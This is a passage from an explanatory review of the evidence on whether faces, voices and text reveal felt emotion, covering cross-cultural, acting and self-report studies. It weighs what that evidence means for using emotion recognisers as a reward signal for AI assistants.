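Keltner and Cordaro argue that laboratories rarely provoke real fear or anger. If so, the experiments may miss expressions that stronger emotions would produce. Judo winners are a useful test because they have presumably just felt an intense emotion. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies, in which 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners produced a Duchenne smile. All eight smiles in the first study came during a social interaction. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighter's reported happiness did. Some other field studies have found the predicted expressions, but such findings have generally not replicated.

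Strong emotion is therefore not enough to produce the predicted face, at least for happiness. The objection that laboratory emotions are too weak may hold up better for anger and fear, but it matters less for assistants. A broken spreadsheet formula usually causes mild annoyance, so weak laboratory emotions may be closer to a user's feelings than the emotions of a judo final are.

Adults may also hide what they feel, particularly in front of a camera, but three-year-olds have had less practice at this. According to Emotion Researcher's *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions*, Gaspar and Esteves (2012) recorded children of that age during emotional episodes and saw plenty of facial movement. But it matched the predicted expression in only 27% of cases for joy, 11% for fear, 5% for surprise and none for anger. Suppression probably explains some of the missing expressions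 in adults, but it is unlikely to explain most of them, and it can't explain why people scowl when they aren't angry. Even where suppression is the explanation, developers still have a problem, because a camera can't detect a well-hidden emotion.

The best of these defences is that coders have looked for too few movements and too few emotions. Counting partial expressions raised the rate from 0.13 to 0.23, although the looser criteria probably also produced more false alarms. In the exchange published by Cordaro and colleagues, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and argue that people signal these emotions through other channels.

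*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a much larger study, followed this approach, analysing 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos along with the viewers' reports of what they felt. The reports varied along 21 dimensions, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. This is evidence that faces reveal more than the six classic expressions suggest, and it rests on self-reports, which many large studies don't use. For example, a *Nature* study covered by Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* trained its software on observers' ratings of 186,744 videos. But software could predict a dimension of feeling across tens of thousands of recordings and still be wrong about many individuals.

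### Actors with a full story to work from

Many studies of posed faces give people a one-line prompt. Barrett argues in Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* that a prompt such as "Your cousin just died" pushes people towards stereotypes. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) instead used Howard Schatz's photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. In one scenario, a biker leaves a bar just as somebody backs a Porsche into his Harley.

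Le Mau and colleagues analysed 604 of these photographs. They had 839 people rate the scenarios without seeing the faces, and used the ratings to assign each scenario to one of 13 emotions. Three experts coded the faces by hand, because the available software systematically miscoded some movements. Each face then got a match score:

m = 2 × (movements shared with the predicted expression) / (movements in the face + movements in the predicted expression)

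A score of 1 is a perfect match. If the predicted scowl has four movements and an actor's face shows six, including two from the scowl, the score is (2 × 2) / (4 + 6) = 0.4. Le Mau and colleagues treated 0.4 as enough for a moderate match, which is fairly generous.

Even so, the median score reached 0.4 for only four emotions: awe (0.63), happiness (0.50), fear (0.44) and surprise (0.44). The result for awe is based on only two photographs. More intense scenarios did not produce better matches, as the average across emotions was 0.30 for the 444 most intense scenarios and 0.32 for the full set. This counts against the idea that the predicted faces appear once the emotion is strong enough, although these emotions were acted.

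The actors also made the predicted faces for other emotions. Across the nine expressions that Le Mau and colleagues could test, an average of 58% of the faces that matched an expression came from a scenario for another emotion. The rate was lowest for anger, at 48%. For the intense scenarios the average rose to 77%, possibly because intense situations evoke several emotions at once. For example, a biker whose Harley has just been hit might be angry, shocked and upset.

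An algorithm that grouped similar scenarios found 80 clusters, 34 of which had moderately consistent faces. The faces in only one of the 34 resembled the expression predicted for a single emotion, fear. In another, the actors smiled with raised cheeks, but the scenarios covered happiness, interest, pride and surprise. Ten of the twelve most consistent clusters contained only two to four photographs, and a few faces can easily look alike by chance, so the clusters are not good evidence of new emotions.

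This study's obvious weakness is that actors needn't feel what they portray. Still photographs also miss movement, so Le Mau and colleagues had to estimate the results for expressions that involve moving the head or eyes, such as those for amusement and embarrassment. If anything, though, using actors should make the predicted expressions easier to find. The review *The impact of acting training on emotion recognition and expression* describes an experiment in which actors posed more intense expressions than other people did for all six classic emotions.

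### Working back from a scowl to anger

Le Mau and colleagues report that actors scowled in about 30% of their angry poses, and that meta-analytic evidence shows a similar rate among people who are angry. Suppose that 10% of people who aren't angry also scowl, and that 10% of an assistant's users are angry at a given moment. Both 10% figures are assumptions.

If 100 of 1,000 users are angry and 30 of them scowl, and 90 of the other 900 also scowl, then 30 of the 120 scowling users are angry. A recogniser that treats every scowl as anger would be wrong about three in four scowling users and would miss 70 of the 100 angry ones.

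The answer changes a great deal with the base rate, which is the share of users who are angry to begin with:

| Share of users who are angry | Angry users who scowl (per 1,000) | Other users who scowl (per 1,000) | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 99 | 3% |
| 10% | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| 30% | 90 | 70 | 56% |
| 50% | 150 | 50 | 75% |

In every row, a scowl triples the odds of anger, because angry people are three times as likely to scowl as other people. Only the starting odds differ. The absence of a scowl is very weak evidence against anger. With a base rate of 10%, a user who isn't scowling still has an 8% chance of being angry.

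The assumed rate of scowling without anger, a figure most studies leave out, matters just as much. With 10% of users angry, a scowl would mean anger 40% of the time if 5% of the others scowled, but 14% of the time if 20% did.

The photographs of actors allow a rough check of the assumed 10%. Le Mau and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of scowls that weren't angry, which was about half. The term usually means the share of non-angry cases with a scowl, which we can estimate from their other figures. They assigned 128 of the 604 scenarios to anger. If actors scowled in 30% of those, that is about 38 scowls, so there must have been about 38 more among the other 476 photographs, or 8%. The assumed 10% is therefore reasonable for actors, but nobody knows whether it holds for people trying to concentrate on a screen.

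The check also shows how much a dataset's mix of emotions can inflate an expression's apparent accuracy. Anger made up 21% of the scenarios, and about half of the scowls occurred in anger scenarios. If the actors had responded to each emotion with the same faces but only 10% of the scenarios had involved anger, that share would have been about 29%.

Real-world base rates for emotions are hard to find. Calvo, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2014), in *Recognition of Facial Expressions of Emotion is Related to their Frequency*, had 30 people record the expressions they saw in daily life. Happy faces were the most common basic expression, at 31% of 2,462 sightings. But these are counts of faces, and using them as the base rate for happiness would assume that expressions reliably show emotion, which is the question at issue. The base rate for an assistant will also vary by task, since people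 disputing a bill are probably angrier than people looking for a recipe.

Combining cues can help considerably. In the commentary summarised by the Association for Psychological Science, Jessica Tracy and her co-authors propose measuring the body, voice and head movements along with the face. If a harsh tone of voice also tripled the odds of anger, independently of the scowl, a user who showed both would have a 50% chance of being angry, up from 25% with the scowl alone. Real cues overlap, so the gain would usually be smaller.

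### Acted and spontaneous speech

Researchers who study the voice have relied heavily on actors because acted recordings are cleaner and easier to control, according to *Good vibrations*, a review of vocal expressions of positive emotions. In *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017) tested how closely acted speech resembles spontaneous speech. They collected 1,877 single-sentence clips from 23 datasets in five European languages and had six people rate them. On a scale from 0 to 4, emotional intensity averaged only 1.58 for acted clips and 1.28 for spontaneous ones. The researchers set aside 781 clips because the raters heard little or no emotion in them.

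Acted speech differs from spontaneous speech in more than intensity. Juslin and colleagues chose 117 acted and spontaneous clips of matched intensity and asked 32 students to rate how genuine the emotion sounded, again from 0 to 4. Spontaneous clips averaged 3.45 and acted ones 2.66. *The neural basis of authenticity recognition in laughter and crying* reports that listeners also rated acted laughs and cries as less authentic and less aroused than real ones.

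Juslin and colleagues measured 13 acoustic features, such as pitch and speaking rate, in 428 clips to find out what listeners were hearing. For most features, emotion changed the voice in much the same way whether or not the speaker was acting. Its effect differed between acted and real speech for five features at low intensity and three at medium intensity. In low-intensity clips, for example, actors playing happiness varied their pitch more than happy people did, and angry people spoke faster than actors playing anger. A recogniser trained on actors would learn something useful about real speech, but it might learn to associate happiness with a livelier voice than happy people usually have.

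The evidence that weak emotions are to blame is stronger for the voice than for the face. Seventeen listeners labelled 60 spontaneous clips, choosing from eight emotions and "other". On average, 72% of them chose the most popular label for high-intensity clips, 58% for medium and 46% for low, compared with 11% expected by chance. But these figures measure only how much listeners agreed, and for many of the clips there was no record of what the speaker felt. The intense clips were also overwhelmingly negative, with happiness accounting for only 3% of the labels. An assistant probably hears calm, mildly pleased speech most often, and this gives listeners the fewest cues to emotion.

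### Why activation is easier to hear than valence

Emotion affects the voice by changing a speaker's breathing, the vibration of the vocal folds and the movements of the mouth. An agitated person tends to speak in a higher and faster voice, whether the cause is good or bad. The sound of the voice therefore indicates activation fairly directly, but valence has no equally simple effect.

The measurements by Juslin and colleagues fit this account. Happy and angry speakers both had higher-pitched voices than sad speakers, and several other features distinguished happiness, anger or both from sadness. No single feature separated happiness from anger, which are both high in activation but opposite in valence. Juslin and colleagues take their results as evidence that the voice conveys specific emotions and not just activation. Combinations of features may do this, and angry speech was faster than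 fearful speech in the low-intensity clips. But nearly all the differences they found were between sadness and more activated emotions, as one would expect if the features mainly tracked activation.

For a training reward, valence matters more than activation, because a delighted user should raise the reward and a furious one should lower it. A recogniser that relied on pitch and speed could confuse the two. The user's words usually help, since few people say "this is wonderful" and "this is useless" in the same circumstances. Words may be one reason why observers of the *MuSE* recordings of students' monologues agreed with the speakers' own ratings more on valence than on activation. A listener can easily hear a change in activation and still give a rating that doesn't match how calm or excited the speaker reports feeling.

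## Experiments in which people judge the emotions of others

Emotion recognition systems trained on observers' labels reproduce the observers' habits, so experiments on how people judge emotion help show what the training data contains. These experiments also shaped the software more directly. *What's Not Written on Your Face* says that most emotion recognition systems are based on Paul Ekman's research from the 1960s.

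### Matching faces to words

In the classic experiment, participants look at a photograph of someone posing an expression and pick the matching emotion from a short list. In a common variant, they hear an emotion word or a brief story and pick the matching photograph. According to Lisa Feldman Barrett, Westerners give the answer the researchers expected about 85% of the time. Random guessing among six options would produce that answer 17% of the time.

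Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen took this test to the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who had seen little Western media and so had little chance to learn Western expressions from it. Participants heard a story, such as one about a man looking at something that smells bad, and mostly chose the predicted photograph from a set of two or three. According to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, researchers also asked people in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died, and Americans recognised the posed emotions with high accuracy.

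When Ekman wrote in 1993 that nobody had strong evidence of cultures disagreeing about expressions such as fear and anger, few researchers had looked outside literate societies. Barrett and colleagues point out that, until 2008, the case for universal recognition rested largely on three papers covering four samples from remote societies. E. Richard Sorenson, a member of Ekman's expedition, later described problems with the fieldwork. Interpreters talked with participants and may have steered them towards the expected answers. When participants said something like "she is just looking" about a face, the researchers asked them for an emotion instead.

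Russell (1994), in *Is There Universal Recognition of Emotion From Facial Expression?*, questioned the method. The photographs showed poses that the researchers had selected beforehand. Participants usually judged the whole set, so they could compare the faces with one another. They also had to choose from the researchers' list of emotion words, a format known as forced choice. Someone who thinks a scowling man looks puzzled may pick "angry" because it is the closest word on the list. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which people labeled scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled", and gasping faces "pained", after the researchers gave them stories about those states.

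A short list of options also lets people score well by elimination. Suppose a participant can tell only how pleasant and how activated a face looks, and the options are happy, sad, surprised, afraid, angry and disgusted. Happy is the only pleasant option, and sad is the only unpleasant one with low activation. If surprise also stands out, as activated but neither pleasant nor unpleasant, the participant gets those three right every time. The other three are all unpleasant and activated, so the participant guesses among them and is right a third of the time. The average score is then (1 + 1 + 1 + ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓) / 6, or 67%, even though the participant can't tell fear from anger. Westerners' 85% is higher, so they evidently do see some difference between fear, anger and disgust, but a score well above the 17% expected from guessing is not enough by itself to show this.

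Raters who label data for a recogniser usually do much the same task. Suppose they watch webcam clips of people reading an assistant's answers and choose between happy, sad, angry and neutral. They will probably label a reader who frowns at a difficult paragraph as angry or neutral, because the list doesn't include "concentrating". The raters may agree almost perfectly, but an assistant trained on their labels would still learn to avoid difficult paragraphs.

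### What people see without the list

The simplest alternative to having people choose from a list of emotions is to let them describe each face in their own words. Barrett and colleagues report that when people in cities do this, they give the expected emotion with moderate consistency for posed faces and weak consistency for spontaneous ones. Spontaneous faces are the kind a recogniser has to classify in use.

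Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, asked 43 Hadza adults in Tanzania and 45 Americans to name the emotions shown in faces. The Americans gave the expected emotion, or a synonym, 73% of the time, and the Hadza 24%. The Hadza did best with the scowl, which 65% of them called angry. But their word for anger also made up 26% of their answers to the pouting face and 21% to the wide-eyed gasp that is supposed to show fear. Only 7% called the gasp fearful.

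Free labelling has its own bias, because people can recognise an emotion without naming it. Gendron and colleagues counted only 21 clear terms for mental states in a Hadza dictionary, and nearly half of the Hadza answers described actions such as crying or looking. Differences in vocabulary, or in how people interpret a question about a face, may therefore explain some of the gap between 73% and 24%.

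Sorting photographs avoids some of this difficulty, since participants don't have to name anything while they sort. In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (2014), Gendron, Roberson and colleagues asked 54 Himba participants from remote villages in Namibia and 67 Americans to sort 36 photographs of faces into piles by the feeling expressed. The photographs showed six people, each posing five emotions and a neutral face. Half of the participants heard the six emotion words before sorting.

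Without the words, the Himba grouped smiling faces together and wide-eyed faces together, but they mixed up the scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. Even the Americans put the faces meant to show sadness and disgust together. When the Americans heard the words, their piles matched all six categories, but the words changed the Himba piles only slightly. The experiment is weak evidence that emotion words create the universal pattern, though it is often cited for this. On a measure of how consistently people grouped the same expressions, the words raised the average across both groups from 54% to 59%, just short of statistical significance. The difference between the cultures was much clearer, at 50% for the Himba and 67% for the Americans.

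In *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues made the task as easy as they could. Two of the researchers learned the language of the Trobriand Islands in Papua New Guinea and lived there for months. They then showed 68 children and adolescents six photographs and asked them to touch, for example, the sad face. A comparison group of 113 Spanish children did the same task.

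| Emotion word | Spanish children who chose the predicted face | Trobriand children who chose the predicted face | Trobriand children's most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 100% | 58% | smile (58%) |
| Sadness | 98% | 46% | pout (46%) |
| Fear | 93% | 31% | gasp (31%) |
| Disgust | 83% | 25% | gasp (29%) |
| Anger | 91% | 7% | gasp (30%) |

The Trobriand children found the "angry" face less often than the 17% expected from guessing, and were more than four times as likely to choose the gasping face. According to Barrett and colleagues, this fits other research in the islands, where people consistently read the gasping face as a threat. A recogniser trained on Western labels would classify the same face as frightened, so an assistant relying on it might reassure someone who was trying to look menacing.

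The children's answers followed a pattern. Crivelli and colleagues analysed which faces and words went together and found that two dimensions, which they interpreted as valence and activation, explained about 97% of it. In a second study, with 36 children on Matemo Island in Mozambique, 56% matched the smile to happiness and between 22% and 53% chose the predicted face for the other emotions. Children were no better at matching video clips than photographs.

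Culture may not explain the whole gap between the groups. Matsumoto and Hwang (2017) warn against the "cultural attribution fallacy" of crediting culture with a group difference without evidence that culture caused it. Spanish schoolchildren have more practice with tests and photographs of strangers, which may have helped them. The Trobriand children also chose the neutral face for happiness 23% of the time, and most earlier studies didn't offer a neutral face. But neither explanation accounts well for anger, for which the Trobriand children clearly preferred a different face.

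Gendron and colleagues counted eleven experiments in small-scale societies published since 2008, four of which supported universal recognition. In three of those four, participants chose from a set of options. In one experiment in Burkina Faso, described by Crivelli and colleagues, people chose the expected emotion 47.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. They did so 84% of the time for happiness but 30% for fear.

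People from very different cultures seem to agree most on valence. In a second experiment with the Hadza, participants heard a story and chose between two faces. They did better than chance when one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant, but much less well when valence didn't distinguish the faces. In a separate 2014 experiment by Gendron and colleagues, Himba participants listening to voices beat chance only if the alternatives differed in valence. So for an assistant used around the world, labels of perceived valence have better support than labels such as "angry" or "afraid". That support is weaker than it appears, though, because the smile was usually the only pleasant face in the set.

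### The same face in another setting

Photographs in these experiments usually show a face against a blank background. The psychologist Hillel Aviezer and colleagues tested the effect of context by pasting the same face onto different bodies. People saw disgust when a disgusted face was on a body holding something dirty, but most saw anger when the same face was on a body with a raised fist. Aviezer and colleagues later showed people photographs of tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. People shown only the bodies could tell the winners from the losers, but people shown only the faces couldn't.

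Context doesn't always affect how people judge a face. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which a scowling face appeared on a body holding a soiled nappy. Children looked back and forth between the face and the body, and the youngest were as likely to base their judgment on one as on the other. Adults looked mainly at the face and judged it independently of the body. How much context matters probably depends on the images and on what people think the task is.

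What a person has just done can also change how others interpret their expression. In one experiment that Barrett and colleagues discuss, people played a game against a computer-generated opponent in which each side could cooperate or compete. Players were less cooperative towards an opponent that smiled after competing than towards one that used the same strategy but smiled after cooperating. Presumably the same smile looked like gloating when it followed a competitive move. Russell (2017) concludes in *Emotion recognition* that people interpret a face in light of other information instead of recognising a fixed emotion in it.

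Showing raters the whole conversation should improve their labels, but it improves the recogniser only if the recogniser also receives the whole conversation. Suppose raters with full transcripts label "great, thanks" as pleased in 70% of cases and annoyed in 30%, depending on whether the answer worked. A recogniser that receives only those two words can at best give every such user a 70% chance of being pleased.

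### Reading one's own group

*On the Universality and Cultural Specificity of Emotion Recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002) combined 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants in total. People recognised emotions across cultures better than chance, but they did better still when the person expressing the emotion shared their nationality, ethnicity or region. This own-group advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, which Elfenbein and Ambady measured by whether the groups lived in the same country, how near they were and how much they telephoned each other.

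"Better" here again means closer to the expected answer. All but four of the 87 experiments used a fixed set of options, and only four used spontaneous facial movements. The own-group advantage is therefore well supported for posed expressions, but the meta-analysis provides little evidence about spontaneous ones.

Studies of the voice show a similar pattern. Laukka and Elfenbein, in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, combined 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44 cultures. Listeners recognised many emotions across cultures, but recognition fell as the cultural distance between speaker and listener grew. One theory, described in *Vocal communication across cultures*, is that expressions have dialects, because people who interact a lot develop small differences in style that outsiders find harder to read. These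 differences have limits, since a frown is unlikely ever to mean what a smile does.

The own-group advantage may explain part of the Trobriand results, because the photographs came from two Dutch collections. The Spanish children were also looking at foreigners, but the expressions were probably more familiar to them. Gendron and colleagues chose African American faces for the Himba study because their facial structure was closer to the Himba's, but the expressions were still American poses.

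Raters from one country will label some users' expressions more accurately than others', and a recogniser trained on their labels will reproduce the difference. Elfenbein and Ambady also found that members of majority groups were worse at judging the emotions of minorities than minorities were at judging theirs. A company that recruits raters in proportion to the population will therefore get most of its labels for minority users from majority raters, who judge those users less accurately.

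### Six million videos

The best evidence for universal expressions comes from outside the laboratory. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to study 16 types of facial expression and thousands of contexts, such as weddings and sporting events, in 6 million videos from 144 countries. According to SciTechDaily, the networks detected "triumph" at rock concerts and competitive sports, and "pain" when people were lifting weights. Each expression was associated with its own set of contexts, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world.

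That 70% describes how similar the regions were, not the share of faces the network read correctly. The study could not measure the network's accuracy because nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt.

The main objection is that the network learned its labels from human raters who, Scientific American reported, were English speakers in India. The network therefore applied one group's reading of faces to the entire world. If spectators in Brazil made the "triumph" face to express something else, the network would still have labeled it triumph. So the study can't show that people everywhere interpret these expressions alike, which was the question in Papua New Guinea.

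But much of the result is about what people do with their faces, and it would hold even if the raters had been wrong about every feeling. If the expression labeled "triumph" were called "pattern 7" instead, it would still turn up at sporting events in region after region. Random mistakes by the network would have made the regions look less alike than they are, so the true similarity could be higher than 70%.

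Other mistakes could have inflated the result. Raters who saw a wedding in the background may have been more likely to call a face joyful, as Aviezer's experiments would predict. If the network learned to use such clues, it was partly matching the setting with itself rather than with the expression. People also chose to film these videos and make them public, often at events where everyone knows roughly how to behave.

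Keltner told the press that the findings support Darwin's theory that expressing emotion in the face is universal. They are equally compatible with Fridlund's view of expressions as messages, because people in a stadium have others around them to signal to. On either view, the findings are evidence against the idea that each culture invents its own expressions. They are less informative about a person alone at a laptop whose formula has just failed, because few people film such moments.

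A later study, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, partly answers the objection about the raters. A team led by researchers at Hume AI had 5,833 people in six countries copy expressions from photographs and rate, in their own languages, what the expressions conveyed. Much of the meaning was similar across countries, so that shared meaning can't be a peculiarity of English speakers in India. Hume AI sells software built on this kind of research, but the study's design is a clear improvement.

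### Shared readings and felt emotions

In most of the experiments with photographs, the people pictured were posing. A participant who answered "afraid" could therefore match the expression the researchers intended, even though the person pictured wasn't feeling fear. Barrett and colleagues argue that such results show agreement with common beliefs about expressions but can't validate those beliefs.

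Agreement among judges can establish that an expression has a shared meaning within a group. If a developer wants an assistant's voice to sound warm, agreement among listeners is the right test, regardless of what, if anything, a synthetic voice feels. Agreement among readers is also the right test of whether a draft email will seem rude to its readers.

A developer who wants to know how the user feels has a different problem, and more raters won't solve it. Suppose any two raters' scores correlate 0.5 with each other, because both reflect a shared reading of the user's expression plus some individual error. Suppose also that the shared reading correlates 0.3 with what users feel. If the individual errors are unrelated to one another and to the feeling, the correlation between the average score of n raters and the feeling is

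0.3 × √(0.5n / (1 + 0.5(n − 1)))

The correlation between the average score and feeling is 0.21 with one rater and 0.29 with ten, while the reliability of the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.91. Adding more raters cannot raise the correlation with feeling above 0.3.

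## Comparisons of outside labels with people's own reports

The most direct way to test whether an emotion label matches what someone felt is to ask them. Several research groups have had people label their own posts, recordings or chat messages, then compared these labels with those from other people or from software.

### Authors and readers of the same posts

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* asked 123 social media users in the United States to upload posts they had written in the past year. The users marked every emotion they believed each post expressed, choosing from the 27 emotions in *GoEmotions* and "neutral". This produced 729 usable posts, 44% of them text only and the rest text with images.

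Outside readers then labelled the same posts using the same list. Each post went to three people who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and to three who differed from the author on at least two of those traits. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts, following the same instructions. The researchers took a majority vote within each group of readers and compared the result with the author's labels.

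| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1, 28 categories | F1, seven broad categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People from the author's demographic group | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| People from other groups | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

These scores are averages across emotions, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. On average, even readers from the author's own group missed 71% of the posts that the author had marked with a given emotion. When these readers did mark a post with that emotion, the author had not done so 62% of the time.

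The language models scored best only because they identified more of the emotions that the posts' authors reported. Their precision was no higher than that of the better human group, and they tended to give more labels than the authors did. They labelled 0.1% of posts as neutral, compared with 6.3% for the authors. A recogniser that so rarely labels text as neutral would find emotions in plain requests.

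Some mismatches were between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement. Merging the 28 categories into seven raised every score, but a shorter list also makes chance matches more likely. Outside readers did well when the author had written "happy" or "thank you", and badly when the wording offered few clues. One badly matched post read "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had marked with love, excitement and optimism. Many of the others came from Reddit discussions that the readers couldn't see.

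The writers marked what each post expressed, not what they had felt when writing it. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether readers can tell what a writer meant to convey. That is probably easier than telling what the writer felt, since people write posts to convey things. Some writers may have marked remembered feelings anyway. For example, it is hard to see the optimism in the text of the post about the dove.

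### Whether newer models do better

The five language models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so an F1 of 0.40 is not an upper limit for software. But better models won't necessarily predict self-reports better. An earlier experiment, *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024), used 1,200 descriptions that people had written of events in their own lives. The writers and five readers each named the writer's emotion and rated how the writer had evaluated the event, for example how pleasant it was and how much effort it took.

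GPT-4's ratings were closer to the readers' average than to the writer's own ratings on 20 of the 21 questions. For effort, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 between GPT-4 and the average reader, 0.48 between GPT-4 and the writer, and 0.44 between the average reader and the writer, so GPT-4 did no worse than people at matching the writer. Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4 had learned the viewpoint of an average observer. Some of its closer agreement with readers is statistical, because an average of five readers contains less random error than one writer's rating. Still, a model that has learned how people usually interpret a story can become very good at predicting readers' ratings while improving much less at predicting writers' ratings.

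The best newer evidence on text comes from a 2026 competition to predict people's ratings of their own feelings. Service-industry workers in the United States answered the question "How are you feeling?" and then rated their valence from 0 to 4 and their activation from 0 to 2. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which gave GPT-5 example answers with the workers' own ratings and had it predict the ratings for other answers. GPT-5's predictions correlated 0.67 with the workers' ratings for valence and 0.55 for activation. A simpler model supplied by the organisers reached 0.56 and 0.30.

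These results are much better, but the task was much easier. The workers were answering a direct question about their feelings, and 48% of the training answers were lists of feeling words. GPT-5 also had examples of how people in the study translated such words into ratings. Someone who asks an assistant to fix a formula provides none of this. In preliminary tests, Hryhoryeva and colleagues found that their language models tended towards stronger ratings, so they instructed the models to choose the weakest value that the text supported. This resembles the over-labelling of the social media posts and suggests that developers should check newer models for the same tendency.

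### What listeners hear and what speakers report

El-Tawil and colleagues trained speech emotion recognisers in the usual way, on observers' ratings of clips from *MSP-Podcast*, and then tested them against the speakers' ratings of their own emotions. WavLM used the audio, while Longformer and ModernBERT used transcripts.

The first test used 273 monologues from *MuSE*, averaging two minutes each, which the students rated immediately after speaking. The second used 2,411 short clips from the acted conversations in *IEMOCAP*, which the speakers rated while watching recordings of themselves. The table gives the CCC of whichever model best matched the observers' ratings.

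| Recordings | Dimension | Model | CCC with observers' ratings | CCC with speakers' own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MuSE* | Activation | WavLM | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| *MuSE* | Valence | ModernBERT | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| *IEMOCAP* | Activation | WavLM | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| *IEMOCAP* | Valence | WavLM | 0.45 | 0.42 |

In the natural monologues, the audio model predicted how excited speakers sounded to observers moderately well, but it was useless for predicting how excited speakers said they were. The valence score of the transcript model, ModernBERT, fell by half when it was tested against speakers' own ratings instead of observers'. Observers rated short segments and speakers rated the whole monologue, but this difference probably explains little of the fall. When El-Tawil and colleagues averaged ModernBERT's predictions over the segments of each monologue, its valence score was 0.28.

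A valence score of about 0.3 against speakers' own ratings is roughly the most a model can reach when it is trained on observers' ratings, because those ratings match the speakers' only about that closely. An engineer could raise the model's score against observers from 0.64 to 0.9 and hardly improve its score against speakers.

The scores barely fell on *IEMOCAP*, but this is weak evidence that such recognisers work on real users, because the speakers were acting and rated themselves from the recording, much as an observer would. The *MuSE* results are a better guide to how recognisers would perform on someone talking to an assistant.

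The obvious remedy is to train on self-reports instead. Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) did this on a much larger scale in *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*. For three weeks, students at the University of Texas at Austin received three short questionnaires a day on their phones. They rated how content, sad and energetic they felt, then recorded a clip describing their situation, thoughts and feelings. After discarding very short clips and those with several speakers, the researchers had 12,285 clips, averaging 25 seconds each, from 934 people. They trained models on some students' ratings and tested them on other students.

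The predictions correlated 0.37 with the students' ratings of contentment, 0.35 with energy and 0.24 with sadness. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.37 means that, given clips from two students, the model gives the more content student the higher score about 63% of the time. For sadness the figure is 58%, and chance is 50%. The models were trained on self-reports, and the people in the clips had been asked to talk about their feelings. Even so, the models picked up far too little information to judge one user's mood from one clip.

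Almost all of the information was in the words. Models that used only a transcript did nearly as well as models that used everything, and their scores fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when the researchers hid explicit emotion words such as "happy". Models that used only measurements such as pitch and loudness reached 0.15 for contentment and 0.11 for energy. Koch and colleagues point out that different phones and rooms distort such measurements, but the result for energy is still consistent with the sharp drop in the activation score on *MuSE*.

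To work as a reward, such predictions must also distinguish replies that please a user from replies that annoy the same user. Koch and colleagues compared predictions with ratings across people the model had never heard before, so some of the 0.37 may come from lasting differences between people. A generally contented student, for example, may talk differently from a generally unhappy one. The score in the 2026 competition also combined differences between people with changes within each person.

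### When the subject matters to the speaker

Scores differ greatly between kinds of content, which the averages do not show. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate from 1 to 5 how personally significant each recording's content was to the speaker. Its instructions included considering whether the speaker was describing something real or hypothetical, and personal or external. The researchers then compared the valence scores at each level.

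On *MuSE*, gpt-oss-20B's own valence predictions had a CCC with the speakers' ratings of 0.8 at the highest level of significance, 0.49 at the next, and near zero at the two lowest. On *IEMOCAP*, the pattern was milder, with 0.7 at the highest level and about 0.25 at the lowest. This makes sense, because someone describing a family illness has reason to say how they feel, while someone describing a hypothetical situation may feel very little.

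But the score of 0.8 needs some caution. A language model, not the speakers, estimated how much the content mattered to them, and the researchers checked a random 10% of its estimates for obvious errors. The same model also made the valence predictions that scored 0.8. It may have rated content as significant partly because the speaker's feelings were easy to read, which would make the high score less surprising. The 273 monologues were also spread over five levels, an average of only 55 per level.

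A wider spread of feelings could also have raised the score. Suppose a model's prediction equals the speaker's valence plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If valence has a standard deviation of 0.5 among speakers, the correlation between prediction and feeling is 0.45. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the correlation rises to 0.83, even though the model's errors are the same size. Significant subjects may well produce both very pleasant and very unpleasant feelings. El-Tawil and colleagues report that significance and valence were almost uncorrelated in *MuSE*, at 0.01, but the correlation would also be near zero if significant monologues fell at both extremes of valence.

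These results, though uncertain, suggest that a recogniser would detect almost nothing about a user's feelings from a request to shorten a paragraph or fix a formula, because such requests have little personal significance. It should do best on conversations about bereavement, illness or a failing relationship, which are also the ones where a good answer is most likely to leave someone sad.

### Customers who thought they were chatting with a bot

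The customer-service experiment by Labat and colleagues has the setting closest to an assistant, with student workers secretly playing the bot. Each participant held 12 written conversations in Dutch, based on invented scenarios about airlines, online shops, travel agencies and telecoms companies. The session took about an hour and a half. Afterwards, participants labelled each of their own messages in their first conversation with emotions from a list. Three observers labelled the same messages from the same list.

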